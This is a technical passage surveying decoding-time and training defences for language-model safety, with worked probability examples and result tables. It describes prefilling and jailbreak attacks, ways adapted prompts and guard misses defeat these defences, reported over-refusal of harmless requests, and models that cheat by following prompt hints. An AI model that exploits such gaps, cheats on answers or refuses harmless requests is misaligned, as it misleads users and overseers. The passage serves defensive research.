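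$$p_\lambda(v)=\frac1Z\,p_0(v)\left(\frac{p_1(v)}{p_0(v)}\right)^{\lambda},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the base model and $\lambda=1$ the aligned model. Values in between interpolate, which produces the same kind of weighted geometric mean as Anchored Decoding. Values above 1 extrapolate: the rule continues in the direction in which alignment training moved the base model and goes past the aligned model.

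Suppose there are only two tokens, one that starts an unwanted answer and one that starts a good answer. The base model gives the unwanted token a probability of 0.30, and the aligned model gives it 0.05.

| $\lambda$ | Probability of the unwanted token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.00001 |

Each increase of 1 in $\lambda$ multiplies the unwanted token's odds by the same factor, here about 0.12. Extrapolation can push a token below both of its original probabilities, but interpolation can't, because the interpolated scores sum to at most one before normalisation.

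However, the direction of the push depends on what alignment training did. If that training rewarded flattery and raised the probability of a flattering opening from 0.30 to 0.40, setting $\lambda=2$ would raise it further, to 0.51. The developer therefore has to know that the aligned model shows the behaviour less often than the base model does.

The theory of alignment training justifies the formula. The usual training objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model. The distribution that maximizes it is proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is the reward for a response $y$, so the ratio of the aligned to the base probability is proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Raising this ratio to the power $\lambda$, multiplying by $p_0(y)$ and normalizing gives the best distribution for a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=2$ therefore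 imitates training with half the penalty. This is exact for complete responses, but DeRa applies the formula one token at a time, which is an approximation.

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation on summarising Reddit posts. They tried six values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10 and compared each with a model retrained at the corresponding penalty. A judge model gave the approximation and the retrained models similar win rates, even in the extrapolated range above 1, where some values beat the original aligned model.

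Extrapolation also amplifies the mistakes of alignment training. When the model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding anything, $\lambda=2$ reduced invented content, but at $\lambda=5$ the model copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent. In one example, the model responded to a request for help with card fraud with instructions at $\lambda=0$, a clear warning at $\lambda=1$ and a garbled warning at $\lambda=10$. Running two models also doubles decoding time and memory.

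### Experts and anti-experts

In DeRa, the base model itself represents what the developer wants to move away from. DExperts, which Alisa Liu, Sap and colleagues introduced in 2021 to steer text away from toxicity and towards chosen attributes, uses two additional models. The expert trains on wanted text and the anti-expert on unwanted text. Language models compute a score called a logit for each token before turning the scores into probabilities. DExperts adds the difference between the expert's logits $z^+$ and the anti-expert's $z^-$ to the base model's logits $z_0$:

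$$z(v)=z_0(v)+\alpha\bigl(z^+(v)-z^-(v)\bigr).$$

This rule multiplies the base probability by $(p^+(v)/p^-(v))^\alpha$ and renormalises. DeRa is the special case in which the expert is the aligned model and the anti-expert is the base. In the two-token example, suppose the base gives the unwanted token a probability of 0.30, the expert 0.05 and the anti-expert 0.80. Setting $\alpha=1$ then lowers the token's probability to 0.006. If the expert and the anti-expert both give it 0.30, its probability stays at 0.30. This can easily happen when neither training set covers an existing behaviour.

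A simpler form of contrast subtracts the unwanted model's logits without adding anything in return. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As the model to avoid, they used a version of it without safety training and gave it a system prompt that encouraged harmful answers. The rule was

$$z(v)=z_{\text{expert}}(v)-\alpha\,z_{\text{amateur}}(v).$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score of responses that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

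The formula itself could account for much of this collapse. At $\alpha=1$, each token's score is the ratio of the two models' probabilities. If both models give a sensible word 0.9 and a nonsensical one 0.0001, each word has a ratio of 1, so they become equally likely. The rule therefore penalises everything the two models have in common, including grammar. DeRa and DExperts don't have this problem, because the difference between the contrasted models is zero where they agree. The result is strong evidence against this formula at full strength, but weaker evidence against contrast in general.

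### SafeDecoding and the first few tokens

SafeDecoding, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, limits both the tokens that a push can promote and the time for which it applies. Its expert is a copy of the original model with extra training in refusing harmful requests. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, describe the procedure. At each step, the software ranks the tokens by probability under each model and takes the top $k$ from both lists. It increases $k$ until at least $c$ tokens appear in both. Each of these candidates receives the score

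$$F(v)=p_0(v)+\alpha\bigl(p_1(v)-p_0(v)\bigr),$$

where $p_0$ is the original model and $p_1$ the expert. The software then normalises the scores and picks a token.

Requiring both models to rank a token highly prevents the push from promoting nonsense. The score is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities when $\alpha$ is below 1, and moves beyond the expert's probability, away from the original model's, when $\alpha$ is above 1. Because the formula uses probabilities instead of logits, a large enough $\alpha$ can reduce a token's score to zero. For example, a token with probability 0.30 in the original model and 0.05 in the expert reaches zero at $\alpha=1.2$.

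SafeDecoding also falls back to the original model. It does so after the first few tokens, to save computation and protect the quality of the text, so it relies on those tokens to determine the rest of the answer.

SafeDecoding usually suppresses harmful answers to ordinary harmful requests. In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested it on 3,200 such requests. Harmful answers fell from 4.2% to 0.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 13.4% to 1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The consensus experiments lack this kind of evidence, a reduction of about tenfold or more in a behaviour the models already had. With SafeDecoding, each of five kinds of jailbreak succeeded at most 0.7% of the time on Llama-3, but two of the five still succeeded about 14% of the time on Qwen2.5.

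SafeDecoding fails against prefilling, an attack in which someone supplies the first words of the model's answer. In tests by Wang, Zhu and Cheng with 20 prefilled tokens, 34.2% of attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded without a defence and 34.5% with SafeDecoding. Fang and colleagues found a success rate above 80% on Llama-3 with SafeDecoding, compared with 78.8% without it. Both papers attribute the weakness to what Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment, in which safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and later tokens stay close to what the model would have produced before that training. Such a model has learned to begin a refusal but not to recover from a harmful opening, and SafeDecoding's expert appears to have the same gap.

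The method also causes many needless refusals. Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested Llama-2-7B on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The rate of needless refusals rose from 20.0% to 28.4% when a judge model classified the responses, and from 26.8% to 65.6% when the researchers searched for typical refusal phrases. The two measures may differ because the rule often produces an apologetic opening, after which the original model answers the question anyway. Speed is a smaller concern, since generating a token took 2% to 7% longer.

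### Protection after the opening

A rule can protect the rest of the answer only if its expert can recover from a bad start and the rule keeps using that expert. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding keeps using a small expert model, TinyLlama-1.1B, which Wang, Zhu and Cheng fine-tuned to refuse even after a harmful opening. The small model must share the large model's token vocabulary but can come from a different model family.

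The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model processes them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. Every seven tokens, the software computes the match ratio, the share of drafted tokens that the combined distribution accepts. On harmless requests, the two models mostly agree and the ratio is high. The rule then relies mainly on the large model, with a weight of $\alpha=0.3$ on the difference between the models.

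A low ratio suggests that the large model is answering a request the small one would refuse. The rule then raises $\alpha$ to 0.8 and considers tokens that *either* model ranks highly. In the middle of a harmful answer, the large model may rank a word like "sorry" so low that a rule requiring both models to rank it highly would exclude it.

The table shows how often attacks with 20 prefilled tokens succeeded. The "fine-tuned large model" received the same kind of safety training directly.

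| Large model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Fine-tuned large model | Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.2% | 34.5% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.4% | 30.6% | – | 5.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 26.7% | 10.3% |

With a weight of 0.8, the rule only interpolates between the models. If the expert gave a token a probability of 0.05, the rule would lower that token's probability from 0.30 to only 0.10. The large reductions on Llama 2 therefore depend on how rarely the small model continues a harmful answer. For Vicuna, which had weaker safety training, the researchers used a weight of 2, which makes the rule extrapolate past the expert, and it clearly outperformed direct fine-tuning.

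False refusals on Llama-2-7B hardly rose, from 20.0% to 20.8%. The main drawback was in mathematics, where interference from the weak small model lowered Llama-2-13B's score on school maths problems from 32.3% to 26.5%. Generation took 8% to 29% less time per token. The models are old by current standards, and none has more than 13 billion parameters.

Like CleanGen's suspicion score, the match ratio detects only disagreement between models, so it misses behaviours they share. If the small model flatters users as readily as the large one, the ratio stays high and the rule never switches.

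SafeThinker adds a classifier that uses the model's internal activations to sort requests before the model answers. Clearly harmful requests get a fixed refusal. Apparently harmless ones go to a "twin", a copy of the model fine-tuned to recover from harmful openings. For uncertain requests, SafeThinker compares the original model's next-token probabilities with the twin's at every step. If they are similar, it averages them; otherwise, it uses the twin's most likely token.

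SafeThinker reduced the success rate of 20-token prefilling attacks on Llama-3 from 78.8% to 5.5%. One type of jailbreak still worked on Qwen2.5 in 9.4% of attempts, down from 43.2%. Llama-3's score for conversational quality fell from 6.56 to 6.39 out of ten with SafeThinker, and to 5.80 with SafeDecoding.

Most of the protection against prefilling comes from the twin's training, not from the decoding rule. When Fang and colleagues sent every request to the twin alone, only 0.6% of prefilling attacks succeeded, fewer than with the full system. The twin alone gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of ordinary harmful requests. The decoding rule helped more against complicated jailbreaks, one of which succeeded 6.6% of the time against the twin alone and never against the full system. The system also has to keep the twin in memory. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack which the classifier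 confidently labels harmless would avoid the closer checks.

### Penalising what the base model prefers

A developer who has no specially trained expert can use the base model as a guide to what to suppress. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, call a token "base-favoured" if the base model gives it a higher probability than the aligned model does. They regard such tokens as places where safety training has not finished its work. At each step, their rule subtracts a penalty from the aligned model's logit for these tokens:

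$$\text{penalty}(v)=\alpha\bigl(z_{\text{base}}(v)-z_{\text{aligned}}(v)\bigr).$$

For a base-favoured token, this is the same adjustment as DeRa with $\lambda=1+\alpha$, but all other tokens keep their logits. In the two-token example, with log-probabilities as the logits and $\alpha=1$, the unwanted token's probability falls from 0.05 in the aligned model to 0.009, compared with 0.006 under DeRa with $\lambda=2$.

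This rule moves away from the base model, whereas a consensus rule falls back to it. Moving away makes sense in this experiment because the base was the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has never learned to refuse. It would make much less sense if the base were already the safer of the two models.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty reduced the success rate of attacks with four prefilled tokens from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than two percentage points. The largest drop was 4.7 points, on a test of recognising toxic text. None of these tests measures how often the model refuses harmless requests, and an increase in those refusals would be the most obvious side effect.

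The penalty probably has side effects, because it is not very specific. The most common base-favoured tokens were punctuation, formatting and ordinary words, not harmful content. Harmless prompts also had many of these tokens, about 30 per step early in an answer, compared with 45 for harmful prompts. On harmful prompts, the KL divergence between the model's output and the base model rose from 1.8 to about 10 at the start of the answer and was still about 6 later. The method evidently changes far more than the behaviour it targets, since removing a behaviour that appears in 30% of answers requires a KL divergence of only 0.36 nats for the entire answer.

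It also requires both models to run at every step. Bach and colleagues therefore trained the correction into the model, and report that this reduced attack success by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models.

### How much the results depend on the attack

Each of these papers uses its own attacks and models, so their figures are hard to compare. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven existing defences against the same seven kinds of jailbreak. Two of the defences, ROSE and Self-CD, use contrastive decoding. The paper's own method, also called TERM, scales some of the model's internal activations when its attention becomes unusually diffuse, without changing the decoding rule. The table gives the average share of attacks that each defence stopped, then the share of harmless requests it refused.

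| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% / 5.6% | 41% / 5.0% | 30% / 13.7% |
| ROSE | 80% / 9.5% | 45% / 3.0% | 51% / 18.3% |
| Self-CD | 55% / 6.3% | 38% / 4.0% | 32% / 14.8% |
| TERM | 97% / 1.4% | 98% / 0.6% | 89% / 6.8% |

ROSE doubled the average share of attacks stopped on Llama-3.1 but barely changed it on Qwen2.5. Results also varied widely between attacks. On Qwen2.5, ROSE stopped 99% of one kind and none of another. A good result with one model and a few attacks is therefore weak evidence that a contrastive rule will work on other models or attacks.

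TERM did much better and kept 94% of the undefended model's speed on Llama-3.1, where it was also faster than both contrastive methods. However, TERM's researchers designed the comparison and left attacks adapted to the defence for future work. Most of the evidence on decoding defences also lacks tests against adapted attacks, which matter because an attack developed against the undefended model is not necessarily the best one against the defended model.

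A prompt can weaken DeRa by making the unwanted token likely under both models, which leaves little difference to amplify. An attacker who adapts to DeRa might look for such prompts. In the two-token example, if a prompt raises the token's probability to 0.95 in the base model and 0.90 in the aligned model, setting $\lambda=2$ lowers it only to 0.81. Wolf and colleagues' argument that suitable prompts exist for any behaviour a model retains therefore remains a concern here, with the same caveat about rules that combine several models.

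### Detecting harm and going back

Changing every token is wasteful if most answers are harmless. Some systems instead monitor the text with a guard model, a classifier for harmful content, and intervene only when it flags something. CARE hides the latest 40 tokens from the user. If the guard flags the text, CARE deletes those tokens and generates them again, up to five times.

Hu and colleagues compared several ways of writing the replacement. The simplest is to sample again from the same model. Another uses the contrastive rule that had ruined quality when applied to every token. In their own method, the model apologises, criticises its previous text and continues from there. In the table, quality is the percentage of comparisons won against GPT-4o, and the wait is the user's average delay, measured in tokens.

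| Method | Harmful responses | Quality | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55% | 0.01 | – |
| Go back and sample again | 10.06% | 58.3 | 66 |
| Go back and use contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.6 | 58 |
| Go back and add self-criticism | 4.53% | 56.0 | 57 |

Limiting the contrastive rule to flagged passages preserved most of the quality and also made the output safer. Sampling again helped surprisingly little, given that only 12.28% of responses were harmful without any intervention, probably because the text before the deleted passage already commits the model to a harmful answer. In support of this explanation, longer buffers with a single retry reduced harmful responses to about 1%, while more retries with a short buffer left the rate at around 4.5%. The longer buffers meant an average wait of 120 tokens and some loss of quality.

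How far such a system can reduce a behaviour depends on its detector. Suppose a model gives bad answers 30% of the time, and the detector catches 90% of them and never flags a good one. If the system starts again after each flag until an answer passes, about 4% of the final answers are bad. If the detector catches only half of the bad answers, about 18% are. A hostile prompt weakens the protection even with the better detector, because the system keeps sampling until an answer passes. If the prompt raises the model's rate of bad answers to 90%, about 47% of the final answers are bad.

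*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks the text one claim at a time, where a claim is roughly a sentence. If the guard flags a claim as unsafe, the method returns to the start of that claim and tries again. If it makes no progress, it adds noise to the model's stored internal state to produce more varied attempts. Kang and colleagues assume that any longer answer containing a flagged claim is also unsafe. They state that, under this assumption and without the added noise, the method produces exactly the distribution obtained by drawing complete answers and keeping only those the guard approves.

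That theorem appears to be too strong, because returning to the start of one claim leaves the earlier claims in place. Suppose an answer has two equally likely openings, both acceptable to the guard, and the next claim is bad 10% of the time after the first opening and 90% of the time after the second. Among complete answers without a bad claim, only one in ten has the second opening. But software that goes back a single claim keeps the opening it already drew, so half of its answers have the second one. This would be harmless with a perfect guard, but if the guard missed 10% of bad claims, 24% of the final answers would be bad, compared with 9% if the software restarted the whole answer after each rejection.

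C-SafeGen also provides a statistical certificate. The developer runs the system on a set of calibration prompts and computes an upper limit on the risk, which holds with a chosen probability if future prompts resemble those in the set. The certified risk is one minus the guard's score for "safe". A harmful answer that the guard scores as safe therefore counts as low risk, so the certificate does not limit how often such answers occur.

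On two sets of harmful requests with attack text added, C-SafeGen had the lowest risk of the six methods tested, and its risk stayed below the chosen limit of 10% in every setting. The researchers had optimised the attack text against the model that writes the answers, not against the guard. C-SafeGen took less than five seconds per answer when the guard reused earlier computations, while generating ten answers and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds.

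A guard is most useful for behaviours that are visible in the text, such as instructions for a crime. Deception is harder to guard against because Domingues and colleagues' judges used reference answers, which do not exist for a user's new question.

### Training the behaviour out

Developers who have named a behaviour and collected examples of it can also train the model to stop. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of cheating in which a model follows a hint in the prompt to a wrong answer. The two base models already switched to the hinted answer on 26.1% and 19.8% of the questions they answered correctly without the hint. The researchers fine-tuned both models to cheat much more often, then tried to remove the behaviour with 1,000 questions that contained similar hints.

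PEARL, the paper's own method, uses reinforcement learning. It stores answers in which the model cheated, cuts them off at random points and has the model continue. The model receives a reward if it still reaches the correct answer. This trains it to recover from a bad start, which the expert in SafeDecoding could not do. The table compares PEARL with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, reinforcement learning without the bad starts, and an unlearning method that trains the model to make the cheating answers less likely.

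| Model or method | GPT-OSS-20B: cheating | GPT-OSS-20B: correct despite hint | Qwen3-4B: cheating | Qwen3-4B: correct despite hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.1% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 42.9% |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3% | 14.0% | 71.9% | 9.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 5.9% | 51.1% | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| Unlearning | 44.7% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 6.6% | 50.8% | 74.8% | 1.3% |
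| PEARL | 2.0% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 48.1% |

PEARL and ordinary fine-tuning removed the cheating that the experimenters had added and most of the cheating that the base models already did. Falling back to the base model could have removed only the added cheating. On Qwen3-4B, unlearning gave the lowest cheating rate in the table, but the model could hardly answer any question that contained a hint, so the rate of a behaviour is not enough to judge a method.

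The trained model runs alone, so it avoids the extra computation that most decoding rules need. A decoding rule is easier to adjust, since a developer can quickly change $\lambda$ for one subject or one group of users. The two approaches also work together. For example, the experts in SafeThinker and Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding learned to recover through this kind of training.

Later training can bring a suppressed behaviour back. He, Jiang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the corrected models again, either on the original bad examples or on unrelated reasoning problems. In most settings, cheating and other harmful behaviour returned least often in models corrected with PEARL. The exception was Qwen3-4B. When it was retrained on a large number of new cheating examples, cheating returned less often if the model had been corrected by ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers than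 by PEARL.
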